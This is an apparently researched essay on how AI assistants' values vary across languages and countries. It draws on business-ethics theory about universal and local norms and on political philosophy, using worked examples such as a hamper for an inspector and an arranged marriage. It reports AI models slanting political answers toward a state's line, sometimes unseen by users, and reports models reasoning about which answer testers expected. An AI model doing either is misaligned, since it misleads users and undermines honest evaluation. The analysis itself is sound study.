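| Deference or caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences | Responsible guidance, harm reduction | Arabic; English |
| Warmth or rigor | Positive framing, encouragement | Accuracy, transparency | Hindi and Arabic; English and Russian |
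| Depth or brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance | English; Arabic |
| Candor or execution | Honesty, intellectual humility | Focus on results, optimization | Dutch; Indonesian |

Claude can express values from both ends of an axis in one conversation, such as warmth and rigor, but the more it expresses those at one end, the less it tends to express those at the other. The axes describe how Claude treats a request, so they aren't evidence for or against Schwartz's oppositions between life goals.

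Together, the four axes capture 15% of the variation in Claude's values. If the 339 values varied equally and independently, four axes would capture only about 4/339, or 1.2%. So the values form patterns, but most of the variation lies outside these four axes. Two languages with identical positions on every axis could still differ in many individual values.

People who write in different languages may also ask for different things, so the researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed. If Hindi speakers asked for encouragement more often, that alone should not make Claude look warmer in Hindi. But the adjusted comparison also leaves out the extra warmth that friendly users receive when Claude answers in kind.

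### One business plan in Hindi and Russian

Claude's responses differed most across languages in warmth and rigor. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude was more polite, used more humor, and affirmed people's ideas and work more often. In English and Russian, it was more likely to challenge assumptions, correct details, and ask for evidence.

Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask Claude for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and may come away with different impressions of how good it is. If the plan assumes that a tenth of the town's households will subscribe in the first year, Claude might begin its Russian answer by asking for evidence for that figure. In Hindi, it might praise the idea and suggest near the end that the figure needs checking. Both answers question the figure, but the Hindi speaker may be more willing to borrow money for the business.

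The example also shows how hard it is to separate tone from substance, which OpenAI's policy requires. Praise looks like a matter of tone, while challenging an assumption is a matter of substance. In Claude's answers, the values behind these two behaviors lie at opposite ends of one axis, so an answer that expresses more of one tends to express less of the other. If a company allows a warmer tone in one language, its assistant may also raise fewer objections in that language.

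These differences are averages, and individual conversations vary much more. In the comparison between models, for example, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 standard deviations towards deference and Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 towards caution, a gap of 0.38. If conversations with each model follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than a random one with Sonnet 4.6 about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were alike.

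The study had more than 15,000 conversations per language, so it could detect gaps far smaller than that. A single user might never notice such gaps, but they would affect millions of answers in the same direction.

Some of the measured gap could come from the tool that labelled the conversations. It might score the same behaviour differently in different languages, as happens with questionnaires that lack scalar invariance. For example, it might count Hindi's polite forms as warmth even when the content is neutral. Grammar is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since Claude's warmth in Hindi and Arabic also included jokes and praise for people's work.

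Grouping users by language is also different from grouping them by country. Arabic speakers in Morocco and Iraq encounter the same tendencies in Claude, and a bilingual user in Delhi can encounter different ones by switching from Hindi to English.

### Variation that nobody chose

Anthropic does not know what causes these differences. It has much more training data in some languages than in others, and training Claude to express consistent values may work better in the languages with more data. The kind of text may matter too, for example if professional writing makes up more of the data in one language. Claude may also be responding to real differences in how people talk to one another.

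These explanations call for different responses. If Hindi speakers expect feedback to start with encouragement, Claude's warmth is a sensible local adaptation, and removing it would make the assistant worse. If Anthropic's training worked less well in Hindi, Hindi speakers are getting less scrutiny of their plans than Anthropic intended, and the company should correct this. Anthropic says it isn't yet sure how much of the variation is desirable.

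It proposes tracing the differences to particular data or stages of training. That would show where to intervene, but not which way to change the model's behavior. People might like the warmth even if scarce data caused it, and a difference that accurately reflects local habits might still lead to bad decisions.

### When a state's rules shape the local level

Companies in China must follow content-safety regulations, some of which concern politics. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports tests in which Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China in several languages. Each answer received a "pro-China lean" score between −1 and 1, with mixed answers counting as 0.

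The regulations have not made Chinese models consistently give the government's position. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash, a Chinese model, answered yes and referred to documentation by the United Nations and others. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, while other recent Chinese models rarely refused and more often endorsed the government's position.

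That finding exposes a gap in the transparency OpenAI promises. Users can see a refusal, and a notice can mark a missing passage. But an answer that endorses an official position may look complete, because nothing has been removed and no separate passage has been added. If a government asked for a model trained towards its own political line, users might never see a notice about an omission or addition, even though the training had changed the balance of every political answer.

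Most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. The difference was much larger in the Chinese models. Ozerov notes that Waight and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for countries with little press freedom, which models tend to describe more favourably in the country's own language.

The American results suggest that a state can influence the local level without regulating the developer. If censorship shapes what people publish in Chinese, a model trained on that text may reflect that censorship wherever its developer is based. Chinese developers' larger gap may come from the regulations they also face or from training on more Chinese text, and the tests can't separate the two causes.

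Vals AI also told models that they were deployed inside a company in a particular country. Some gave answers more favourable to China when told the company was in mainland China than when told it was in the United States. A user who can't see this instruction can't know that it affected the answer.

The comparisons between languages are more reliable than any model's exact score, because the same standard applied to each language. An answer counts as pro-China if it agrees with official positions, describes the government positively from a Western liberal-democratic perspective or supports government authority. A true statement that matches an official position can therefore raise the score, and the standard itself reflects a political viewpoint. Results also changed, sometimes substantially, when models had to answer only yes or no, and models then reasoned more often about which answer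 the testers expected.

Local rules can also affect people outside the country. In routine tasks, some models, including OpenAI's newest image model, inserted official Chinese terminology implying that Taiwan is part of China. Some developers have retrained the Chinese model family Qwen to reduce this bias, but it sometimes reappears. A company in Chile that builds a product on such a model could pass on another state's preferences without choosing them or knowing about them.

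### Who decides, and whom they have asked

At OpenAI, any employee can propose changes to the Spec, and people from several departments approve the final text. In February 2025, OpenAI described pilot studies in which about 1,000 outsiders reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, though it acknowledged that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that public input led to several changes in September 2025.

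This consultation concerned the shared level. At the local level, OpenAI's policy emphasises what governments want, which may differ from what the chatbot's users want. The difference may be small when a ministry wants the chatbot to follow an Estonian curriculum, but large when it wants the chatbot to follow a political line.

Nobody set local priorities for Claude, so there was no reason to consult anyone about them. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know what variation speakers of each language want, and that it would need to understand and weigh their perspectives to decide how Claude's values should vary.

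The two assistants also differ in how much users can see of what happens. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes new rules on personal context in the October edition of OpenAI's Model Spec. A model should distinguish what users have said from what it has inferred about them, and answer questions about how it used either fully and accurately. An inferred preference may never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. Under these rules, a user could ask whether advice to stay near their parents was based on an assumption about their values, and correct that assumption if it was wrong. However, OpenAI warns that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

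Someone who uses Claude only in Hindi has no Russian answers to compare with its Hindi ones. Asking Claude about the difference would not help much, because even Anthropic can't yet explain it.

Asking Hindi speakers only which answer they prefer could mislead Anthropic. A person may enjoy the encouraging review of a business plan, then wish for the stricter one after the business fails. Anthropic suggests asking users about their wellbeing, their trust in Claude and the quality of their decisions, then comparing the results with the values Claude expressed. To learn whether the encouragement helped the owner, Anthropic would have to ask again after the first year of sales.

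## A precedent in business ethics: universal norms with room for local ones

Long before AI developers faced the question, companies working in several countries had to decide which of their rules could vary. Wempe's *Four Design Criteria for any Future Contractarian Theory of Business Ethics* reports that British American Tobacco, for example, had a restrictive policy on underage smoking in its Western markets but did not carry it through in Kenya. A firm that applies its home rules everywhere may impose them on people who live differently, but always following local custom may lead it to do whatever each country tolerates.

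In 1994 two American business ethicists, Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee, proposed integrative social contracts theory. It combines a few norms that bind everywhere with a protected space for local ones, much like the two-level design for AI. Most of the debate since then has been about how to justify the universal norms.

### Two kinds of contract

Social contract theories justify rules by the agreement of the people who live under them. Donaldson and Dunfee use two kinds of agreement. One kind, the microsocial contract, is a real, usually unwritten understanding within a community. Their *Precis for Ties that Bind* (2000) describes these contracts as the ethical glue of companies, industries and economic systems. A community can be as large as the European Community or as small as a few friends who buy lottery tickets together (Nichols, 2009, *Multiple Communities and Controlling Corruption*).

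The macrosocial contract is imaginary. Its parties have settled moral convictions and a mix of greedy and generous motives, but they don't know how rich they are or which economic community they belong to. Donaldson and Dunfee argue that such people would let each community write its own norms within a "moral free space". They would accept a local norm as genuine only if most members supported it and were free to leave the community (exit) or object (voice). They would also require local norms to be compatible with universal ones, and would adopt priority rules for conflicts between communities.

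The universal norms, called hypernorms, are principles so basic that people can judge all other norms by them. Procedural hypernorms protect people's rights to leave a community and to have a say in its norms, structural ones protect institutions such as property and fair treatment under the law, and substantive ones concern right and wrong directly. In an AI system, hypernorms would be fixed limits, like OpenAI's red-line principles, and the weights would apply within the moral free space.

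Scharding and Warren (2023), in *When Workplace Norms Conflict*, quote Donaldson and Dunfee's test for a genuine, or "authentic", local norm. Most members of a community must approve of following the norm, most must disapprove of breaking it, and well over half must follow it. An authentic norm is morally binding only if it is also compatible with the hypernorms.

This is stricter than the usual way of setting country weights. A survey average records what people say is important to them, but not whether they act on it, expect it of others, or could safely object to it.

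### A hamper for the inspector

Suppose a British engineering firm bans all gifts to officials. It builds bridges in a country where suppliers send each safety inspector a hamper at the new year, and its local manager asks an AI assistant to draft the card for the hamper.

Suppose also that 85% of the suppliers and inspectors approve of sending a hamper, 70% think badly of a supplier who doesn't, and 90% of suppliers send one. The custom then passes all three parts of the test. If only 30% approved, it would fail, however many suppliers took part. Bribery typically fails because people disapprove of it even where it is common. A system that learned local norms only from behaviour would wrongly count bribery as a norm in those places.

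Scharding and Warren point out that the theory provides no guidance when people follow a practice they disapprove of, unless a hypernorm covers that practice. The theory implies only that no authentic norm exists. A developer would therefore need a separate default for such cases.

The manager must also check for exit and voice. If the inspector delays permits for suppliers who send nothing, the 90% participation may reflect fear rather than consent. The manager could ask whether any supplier has stopped sending hampers, or complained about them, without losing business.

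The custom must then be compatible with the hypernorms. Donaldson and Dunfee conclude that a hypernorm forbids a much larger gift, an aircraft manufacturer's payment of $5 million to a defence minister personally. Nichols describes public corruption as the use of public office for private benefit, which betrays the public's trust. By that standard, the hamper is a bribe if the inspector would judge the bridge differently without it. A $40 hamper that every supplier sends probably wouldn't affect the inspector's judgment, but a $4,000 one probably would. The theory doesn't specify the point between them at which a gift becomes a bribe.

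If the hamper is harmless, the firm's ban and the local custom are both acceptable, but the manager can't follow both. *When Ethical Tones at the Top Conflict* lists the six priority rules for such conflicts.

| Priority rule | Applied to the hamper |
|---|---|
| Dealings within one community follow its norms, if they do no significant harm to others | Doesn't apply, because the firm belongs to two communities |
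| Use any existing norm for settling such conflicts, under the same condition | Favours the hamper if both sides accept that visitors follow local custom |
| Norms of larger or more global communities have priority | Favours the hamper if the custom is national and the ban belongs to one firm |
| Norms that the economy depends on have priority over norms that could damage it | Favours the ban if hampers make inspections less reliable |
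| Consistent patterns among the competing norms count in their favour | Favours the hamper if many other communities allow small gifts |
| Precise norms usually have priority over vague ones | Favours the ban, since "no gifts" is clearer than "something suitable" |

These rules of thumb support different choices in this case, so the theory leaves the gift to judgment. The manager might reasonably send a cheap hamper and record it, or send only the card. An assistant could draft the card either way, with a warning about expensive gifts, but it should refuse to help with the $5 million payment, which the theory rules out.

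### How to find a hypernorm

Wempe points out that the parties to the imaginary contract recognise the substantive hypernorms rather than create them, as anyone else could by looking at the evidence. The contract therefore can't justify the ban on bribery, and the evidence has to do so alone.

Donaldson and Dunfee list eleven types of evidence for a hypernorm, which Scherer (2015) reproduces in *Can Hypernorms Be Justified?* They include widespread consensus, the laws of many countries, industry standards, the major religions and philosophies, and support from international organisations. Another type is consistency with "findings concerning universal values", so Schwartz's surveys could count. Such evidence creates a presumption that a hypernorm exists, which can be defeated by counter-evidence, such as evidence that applying the supposed hypernorm would violate a widely recognised human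 right.

Donaldson and Dunfee tried the method on four cases, which Wempe summarises.

| Case | Evidence for a hypernorm | Evidence against | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| An aircraft manufacturer pays a defence minister $5 million | International bodies, national laws, business codes, accountants, religions, philosophies | Many firms accept such payments as a way to win business | A hypernorm forbids the payment |
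| A delivery firm considers whether to let women drive its vans in Saudi Arabia, which then banned women from driving | The United Nations, the International Labour Organization (ILO), national laws, religions, philosophies | The ban had a religious basis, though most other Muslim countries didn't share it | A hypernorm forbids the discrimination |
| A chemical plant in Korea lets workers go without helmets near overhead cranes | ILO standards, religions, philosophies | The workers prefer comfort | A hypernorm requires feasible safety measures |
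| Market researchers pretend that a client's survey is independent | Support for truth-telling in religions, philosophies, laws and business codes | None of it is specific enough to cover this case | No hypernorm applies |

Donaldson and Dunfee call the process relatively easy and uncontroversial, but these results are hard to reconcile with each other. General religious and philosophical teachings help to establish a hypernorm about helmets, but similar teachings about truth are too general to establish one about deceptive surveys. Wempe finds no clear criterion in any of the four cases and, like earlier critics, asks how many "hits" a norm needs.

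The survey case matters for AI because honesty is one of the limits that Kazeev and Phan would never trade away. A developer who used this method could find strong support for "do not deceive" and almost none for "tell respondents who is paying for the survey". Whether a limit counted as universal would therefore depend largely on how it was worded.

### Whether hypernorms are vague or Western

Scherer notes that the theory includes no method for weighing the types of evidence or for handling disagreements between religions and industry standards. Wempe cites other critics who found that the theory could support a universal right to freedom from slavery but gave too little guidance on how safe a factory should be. That is a serious problem for managers, who face questions about safety more often than about slavery.

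Scherer's other objection is that governments, lobbies and rich organisations compete to shape international standards, so a standard may be widespread because its supporters were powerful. Scherer also cites the charge that the selection of hypernorms may favour the preferences of particular groups, such as white male academics from the West. The checklist gives some grounds for suspicion, since it includes the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich countries, as well as global business organisations and the international media.

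The charge is fairer for some norms than for others, and it is weak for the norm against bribery. Nichols finds condemnation of corruption in Islamic, Jewish, Christian, Buddhist, Sikh, Hindu and Confucian sources, and mockery of it in Taoist ones. Every country also criminalises bribery. Equality between men and women at work is more contested. Scharding and Warren report that people around the world accept a duty to respect women's dignity but disagree about whether this requires firms to let women become executives. An author who derives that requirement from the duty to respect dignity has added a claim that many of those people would reject.

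Donaldson and Dunfee deny that anyone can take a "view from nowhere", and they decline to say whether hypernorms ultimately come from reason or from history. They also refuse to publish a definitive list. They think people should start with a particular decision and then look for relevant hypernorms, because asking a precise question is more likely to produce an answer than deducing one from a ready-made list. Since each finding is only a presumption, new evidence from any culture can overturn it.

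Keeping the list of hypernorms open answers the charge of Western bias better than the charge of vagueness. It lets people from other traditions correct the theory, but a manager who asks what is forbidden still gets a method instead of an answer. Dunfee later conceded that some people applying the theory had real difficulty identifying hypernorms. An AI company is less free to wait for cases than a business ethicist, because its assistant may receive thousands of requests about bribes on the day it is released. The company could publish provisional limits and revise them, but someone would still have to write the first version.

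### The gap between what people value and what is right

Even if everyone agreed that bribery is wrong, that fact about people would not by itself imply the moral claim that bribery is wrong. Philosophers usually trace this point to David Hume, and a related argument is called the "naturalistic fallacy".

Donaldson later made the same point against AI developers in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), written with Tae Wan Kim and John Hooker. They give the example of someone arguing that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest. The conclusion is about what people ought to do, which the premise doesn't address.

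Adding a moral premise would repair the logic. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an earlier paper by the same three authors, considers the premise that "machines ought to have our values". With this premise, a survey does lead to a rule for machines. But the 2019 paper calls a similar premise unacceptable on its face. For example, many societies accepted slavery for long periods, and a machine built on the premise then would have helped slave owners.

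Donaldson and Dunfee faced the same difficulty in 1999. Nichols recounts that they asked what would follow if everyone in the world decided that corruption was good. They wanted to say that it would still be wrong, so they needed arguments that did not rely on opinion. One was that a corrupt official betrays the people the official works for, but this doesn't cover the person who pays the bribe. Another was that bribery deprives honest people of their part in government, but this doesn't cover every kind of corruption. They finally relied on a hypernorm of social efficiency, under which everyone in an economy has some responsibility for providing the goods a society needs. Corruption violates this hypernorm because it destroys such goods.

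The efficiency argument would still hold if opinions changed, but it depends on the effects of corruption. In *The Ethics of "Commercial Bribery"*, Johnsen (2010) used a modified version of the theory to study payments exposed by a court case over Honda's American dealers, and concluded that some of the conduct may have benefited the dealer network. If so, the efficiency argument would not apply to every payment that people call a bribe.

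Any further premise can itself be questioned. Scherer argues that a person who must justify every claim can only go on forever, argue in a circle, or stop at a claim that they simply assert. No account of fixed limits avoids this problem completely, but some stopping points are easier to accept than others, and a developer can at least say openly where the argument stops.

### Power has a place on the circle

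The objection is stronger for a two-level design that relies on the value circle, because power is one of the values on the circle. In the version with 19 values, control over other people is a separate value, called dominance. People everywhere recognise it, and it fits the structure as well as kindness does.

The circle also doesn't show which value should take priority in a conflict. The correlation between self-enhancement and self-transcendence is the same in both directions, so no amount of data about it can establish which should give way. A moral limit specifies which one must, for example that a person's wish to control others must give way to those people's freedom.

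Suppose an employer asks an assistant to write to migrant workers, telling them the firm will keep their passports until their contracts end. The employer's direction on the circle is φ = 180°, which gives self-enhancement a weight of 0.40, self-transcendence 0.10 and the other two values 0.25 each. The system estimates how far each answer serves the four values.

| | Self-transcendence | Openness | Self-enhancement | Conservation | Score at φ = 180° | Score at φ = 0° |
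|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the letter | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Refuse and explain why | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.63 |

The system writes the letter for this employer. It would refuse to write it for someone at φ = 0°, but such a person is unlikely to ask. The measurement and arithmetic are correct, and the employer's priorities fit the circle perfectly, so only a fixed limit from outside the circle would protect the workers.

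The shared ranking of values, with power at the bottom, doesn't help, because the employer's personal weights would replace any default based on it. A low average rank also means only that most people care less about power than about other things. It doesn't determine whether, or how far, the minority who care more about power may pursue it.

### Agreement as evidence

In 1994, Donaldson and Dunfee treated the convergence of religious, cultural and philosophical beliefs as "a clue, even if not as total validation", and did not claim that agreement makes a norm right. On this view, agreement is a clue because when traditions with different starting points reach the same conclusion, the prejudices of one culture are a less likely explanation.

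Such evidence is stronger the more independently the traditions reached their judgments. Suppose that the odds that a practice is wrong start even, and that each tradition is twice as likely to condemn a wrong practice as an acceptable one. Eight independent condemnations would raise the odds that the practice is wrong to 256 to 1 (2⁸). But Nichols's eight traditions influenced one another, and Jews and Christians share some of the same scriptures. If the eight are worth only four independent traditions, the odds are 16 to 1, and if they all repeat one source, the odds are 2 to 1.

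The calculation assumes that traditions' judgments about what is wrong are more accurate than chance, which is itself a moral judgment. The traditions may also share a bias. Men wrote most of the world's old religious and legal texts, so agreement among those texts about the place of women is poor evidence that they are right.

This approach would justify provisional limits on practices that independent traditions condemn, such as bribery and forced labour, but it would not settle whether keeping a worker's passport counts as forced labour, because no ancient tradition addresses passports.

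In *ISCT, Hypernorms, and Business*, Brenkert proposes a reading in which hypernorms are local norms that have gained a special status by converging with the norms of other societies, rather than extra principles above the local ones. This explains where hypernorms come from, but it seems to imply that a norm could lose its status if societies' norms diverged. On this reading, if enough countries came to accept the confiscation of passports, the workers would lose their protection when they most needed it.

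### Agreement for different reasons

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American political philosopher John Rawls asked how a society can be just and stable when its members will never agree on religion or morality. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same political principles for different reasons. A Muslim, a Kantian and a utilitarian could all oppose forced labour without accepting each other's reasons. The Muslim might oppose it because God commands fair treatment of workers, the Kantian because it uses people as mere tools, and the utilitarian because it causes suffering.

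Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce. Parties to a truce keep it only while neither is strong enough to win, whereas people in an overlapping consensus would keep the shared principles even if their own group came to power. An opinion survey can't show which of the two exists, because people give the same answers in both cases while the balance of power lasts.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). Gabriel argues that the task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their moral disagreements, rather than to find the true morality and program it into machines. People would reasonably object to living under someone else's morality, even if that person were certain of it. Human rights are one candidate for a worldwide overlapping consensus. Gabriel also considers asking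 which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society, and combining people's views through voting or similar procedures.

The moral premise is that those who build powerful systems owe the people affected a justification they could accept. This premise is much better than "machines ought to have our values" because it gives the migrant workers a say. Someone behind the veil of ignorance, who might turn out to be either the employer or a worker, would be unlikely to let assistants help confiscate workers' passports. The premise also leaves most questions about families, careers and manners to local or personal weights.

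But Rawls asked for agreement only among reasonable views, and a view that denies other people's equal standing does not count as reasonable. So the employer who believes in a natural right to dominate is excluded before the search for agreement begins. Fixed limits would be hard to defend without some such exclusion, but the exclusion is a moral decision, not a finding about what people share. The consensus may also be only verbal, since people who endorse dignity for different reasons may apply it differently, as they do with women executives.

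### A limited number of human values

Isaiah Berlin, the British historian of ideas, held that there are many genuine human values and that they often conflict, as liberty can with equality or justice with mercy. He thought no formula could rank them for every case. But he rejected relativism, because he saw values as objective in the sense that they belong to human nature, and limited in number. He believed that a person with enough imagination can understand why people in a distant culture lived as they did, even without wanting to live that way.

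This fits the value circle well, because the circle has a short list of widely recognised values that persistently conflict. Berlin adds the moral claim that when two communities order genuine values differently, neither has to be mistaken. That claim would justify much of the local level. An assistant could give the painter and the soldier different advice about a safe job without treating either as confused.

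Berlin's pluralism justifies much less at the shared level. It excludes aims that nobody could recognise as human, but an employer's desire to control workers is easy to recognise. Berlin did think that the first public duty is to avoid extremes of suffering, and that everyone needs some area of freedom that no one may invade. Those convictions would protect the workers, but they don't follow from the existence of many values, so a person could accept Berlin's pluralism and reject them.

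### What cooperation requires

In *Natural Moralities* (2006), David Wong, who commented on the study of cooperation in 60 societies, argues that people developed morality to make cooperation possible and to help individuals order their conflicting desires. In his view, there is no single true morality because more than one can do this well, though some can't do it at all, given what human beings are like. A morality without any norm of returning favours would fail, for instance, because few people go on helping those who never help them.

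Wong's account explains why the values on the circle need different treatment, which the circle itself can't do. Unchecked dominance threatens cooperation in a way that unchecked kindness usually does not. Schwartz and Bardi accounted for the low rank of power in a similar way, but they were explaining why people hold the values they do, whereas Wong uses the function of morality as a standard for judging moralities. Donaldson and Dunfee's efficiency hypernorm is a similar standard for judging practices by what they contribute to a working society.

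Cooperation alone is a weak protection because people can cooperate under very unequal terms. A caste system may run smoothly for centuries, and workers may work hard while their employer holds their passports. Wong therefore adds that an adequate morality must be justifiable, without relying on falsehoods, to the people who live under it. An employer who falsely tells workers that the law requires the firm to hold their passports would fail this test. The test is less decisive if the employer tells the truth and the workers accept because they need the wages.

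The account is also more permissive than many developers would like. Confucius and Xunzi could both have an adequate morality while giving opposite advice about a father who steals, so the shared level would not settle their disagreement. Wong assumes that people want to live together on terms they can accept. Almost everyone wants this within their own group, but a group that can safely exploit outsiders may not want it with them.

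### Letting the people affected argue it out

Scherer thinks the mistake is to look for the content of hypernorms before settling how people should argue about them. The alternative comes from discourse ethics, whose best-known proponent is the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In discourse ethics, a norm is valid if everyone it affects could agree to it in a free discussion. Such a discussion requires open access, equal rights to speak, sincerity and no coercion. Habermas argues that these conditions are not one culture's preference, because anyone who seriously tries to convince someone else already assumes them.

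*The Enduring Potential of Justified Hypernorms* tries to combine this approach with integrative social contracts theory, so that discussion justifies the hypernorms and managers can still use them for guidance. In *Creating Ties That Bind*, Freeman and Harris (2009) similarly want more attention to the process that connects local norms to universal ones.

Discourse ethics would strengthen the demand for exit and voice by applying it to the shared level as well as the local one. To defend a limit, an AI company would have to show that the people affected had a real chance to challenge it, and citing a survey or a treaty would not be enough. This would be difficult because nobody can hold a free discussion with everyone an assistant affects, and the people with the most at stake are often the hardest to include. For example, migrant workers whose employer holds their passports can't easily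 leave, and they risk their jobs if they complain.

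## One request under three sets of weights: who decides what counts locally

A daughter who depends on her parents can find it as hard to object as a worker who depends on an employer. Suppose a 22-year-old woman in a country where most people put conservation values first asks an assistant how to tell her family that she will not marry the man they have chosen. The assistant could help her work out what to say to her parents. It could help her ask a sympathetic aunt to tell them, which is a common way to break such news there. Or it could suggest that she meet the man again before deciding.

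| How far each answer serves | Self-transcendence | Openness | Self-enhancement | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell them herself | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Ask the aunt | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Meet him again | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Suppose also that four fifths of the people in this country have priorities at φ = 270°, towards conservation, and one fifth at 90°, towards openness. The national average weight is then 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.16 on openness and 0.34 on conservation. The woman writes in the language of a religious farming community, and a system that infers her weights from this places her at 270°. In her own settings, she has put independence first, at 90°. The other two values have a weight of 0.25 in every case.

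| Source of the weights | Openness | Conservation | Tell them herself | Ask the aunt | Meet him again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National average | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Her language and community | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Her own statement | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.36 |

Each set of weights produces a different answer. With the national average, the system recommends the aunt, an answer neither group ranks first. As Witte and colleagues warned, the average hides two groups with opposite priorities. The aunt is a close second for both, so she would be a reasonable compromise if one answer had to serve the whole country. But an assistant answers people one at a time, and the woman gains nothing from having her answer adjusted to fit other people's priorities.

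### What fixed limits would settle

The woman asked how to refuse, not whether to, so answering "Meet him again" would break a rule like OpenAI's, that an inferred preference may never override an explicit instruction. It would also break a limit against pressing anyone to marry, and such a limit has support in international law. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (2001), the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin describes the United Nations convention on discrimination against women, which gives both sexes the same rights in marriage, including the free choice of a spouse.

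Without the third answer, the system recommends turning to the aunt if it uses the national or inferred weights, and telling the parents directly if it uses the woman's own. In all three cases, it now helps her refuse. A wrong guess about her priorities does less damage, though it can still hurt her if the aunt tells the parents before the woman is ready.

Similar limits would apply to helping her father. An assistant could help him tell his daughter he is disappointed, but it couldn't write a message threatening to lock her up. It couldn't tell either of them that the law requires her to obey. If she said she feared violence, the assistant would have to put her safety before the wording of her message.

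The limits allow parents to suggest a husband. They don't determine how much conflict she should risk, who should speak first, or whether she should agree to meet someone else. Weights can reasonably affect these decisions, so it still matters where the weights come from.

### Weaker members of a group

In a national average, the woman's parents and brothers count as much as she does, although she is the one who would have to live with the man. Okin (1998), in *Feminism and Multiculturalism*, argues that philosophers who defend special rights for minority cultures overlook inequalities within the group. Preserving a culture usually affects women more than men because much of what people call culture concerns marriage, children and the home, where courts rarely see what happens.

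Okin draws on Laurie Olsen's study of immigrant students at a California high school. The boys tended to feel they could choose between two cultures, while the girls had to negotiate between them and suffered considerably for it. Some girls felt that respecting their parents might mean marrying an older cousin or a family friend they barely knew. They knew their families might disown them or send them abroad if they refused.

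A separate average for women would be of limited help. In *Susan Okin Responds*, Okin explains that an older woman's standing in a patriarchal community depends partly on having raised her children to accept their roles. She may also find it hard to question rules that have shaped her whole life. Okin therefore wants young women in particular to take part when a group negotiates its rights. A developer who followed Okin's approach would ask women of the user's age about marriage advice and report their answers separately.

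A single worldwide setting would also favour some people over others, so dropping local weights would not remove the problem. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which language models often leaned towards male, White, American, liberal and wealthy perspectives. A worldwide setting at 90° would suit this woman, but it would lead to poor advice for her neighbour, who also wants to refuse a match and cares most about staying on good terms with her parents.

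Defenders of local defaults can add that users may override them. This is a good reply for users who know about the setting and can change it safely, but a woman who shares a phone with her family may not want the phone to show that she puts independence first. She should be able to state her priorities in one conversation without the system storing them.

### Guessing from her language

The inferred weights serve this woman worse than the national average does, because the system treats her language as evidence of what she wants. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories like this can hide differences among the people they are meant to represent. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a study in which Liu and colleagues asked models to write as people whose views don't fit their group. The models could fall back on the group stereotype instead. A woman from a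 religious farming community who refuses an arranged match also has views that don't fit her group.

Her question is better evidence of her priorities than her language is. Suppose nine in ten women in her community put conservation first and the rest put openness first, but the second group is 20 times as likely to ask how to refuse a husband. Among the women who ask, those who put openness first then outnumber the others 20 to 9. A system that sets the weights before reading the question ignores this evidence.

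Even so, about 31% of the women who ask would put conservation first. Such a woman might object to this man but be happy for her parents to look for another. The assistant can find out by asking whether she objects to the man or to her family choosing.

The system can still use her language and community to infer local facts, such as how a daughter normally addresses her father and whether parents would take a message from an aunt as a courtesy or an insult. These facts improve its estimates of how well each answer serves a value, but they don't show how much she cares about that value.

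A developer could also ask people what they want from an assistant instead of inferring it from what they value in their own lives. In *ValueCompass*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) asked people in seven countries which of Schwartz's 56 values an assistant should uphold. The answers varied by both situation and country. The study shows a way to ask the question, but its results couldn't supply weights for this woman's community. It had only 112 participants for 28 combinations of country and situation, an average of four each, and none of the situations involved a family dispute.

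### Arguments within a culture

Setting community weights also requires a clear idea of who belongs to the community and what its norms are. Seyla Benhabib argues in *The Claims of Culture* (2018 edition) that cultures are not clearly defined wholes, because their members disagree even about where the boundaries lie. Klien, in *Comments from the viewpoint of Japanese Studies*, finds this argument "convincing, if inconvenient". The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams also denies that cultures are unified or self-contained.

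The woman may have been born into the farming community, work in a city and take her religion more seriously than her parents do. If her religion requires a bride's consent, she can refuse the match in the name of tradition. Bhabha writes in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow* that minority intellectuals and activists have long debated gender among themselves, and that liberalism isn't foreign to many formerly colonised peoples. A system that treats her refusal as a Western idea takes her parents' side in a local argument.

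This objection doesn't rule out all local settings, because people who disagree about marriage can still share a language, holidays and institutions that they want to protect. The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka, whose views Okin sets out, argues that people need a secure culture to choose freely how to live, because their culture makes the options meaningful. Kymlicka generally reserves special rights for groups that respect their members' basic liberties and don't discriminate by sex. Okin replies that virtually no culture would pass that test inside the home. But minority women don't all oppose group rights, and Herr's *A Third World Feminist Defense of Multiculturalism* draws on their voices to defend such rights.

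The political theorist Chandran Kukathas would give communities more freedom. In *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?* (2001), he agrees with Okin that tolerating cultural communities can conflict with women's interests. According to Okin, Kukathas would let an immigrant community try to live by its own ways, even if these include coerced marriages. But the community could not expect outsiders to enforce its norms, and a court should annul the marriage if the woman asked.

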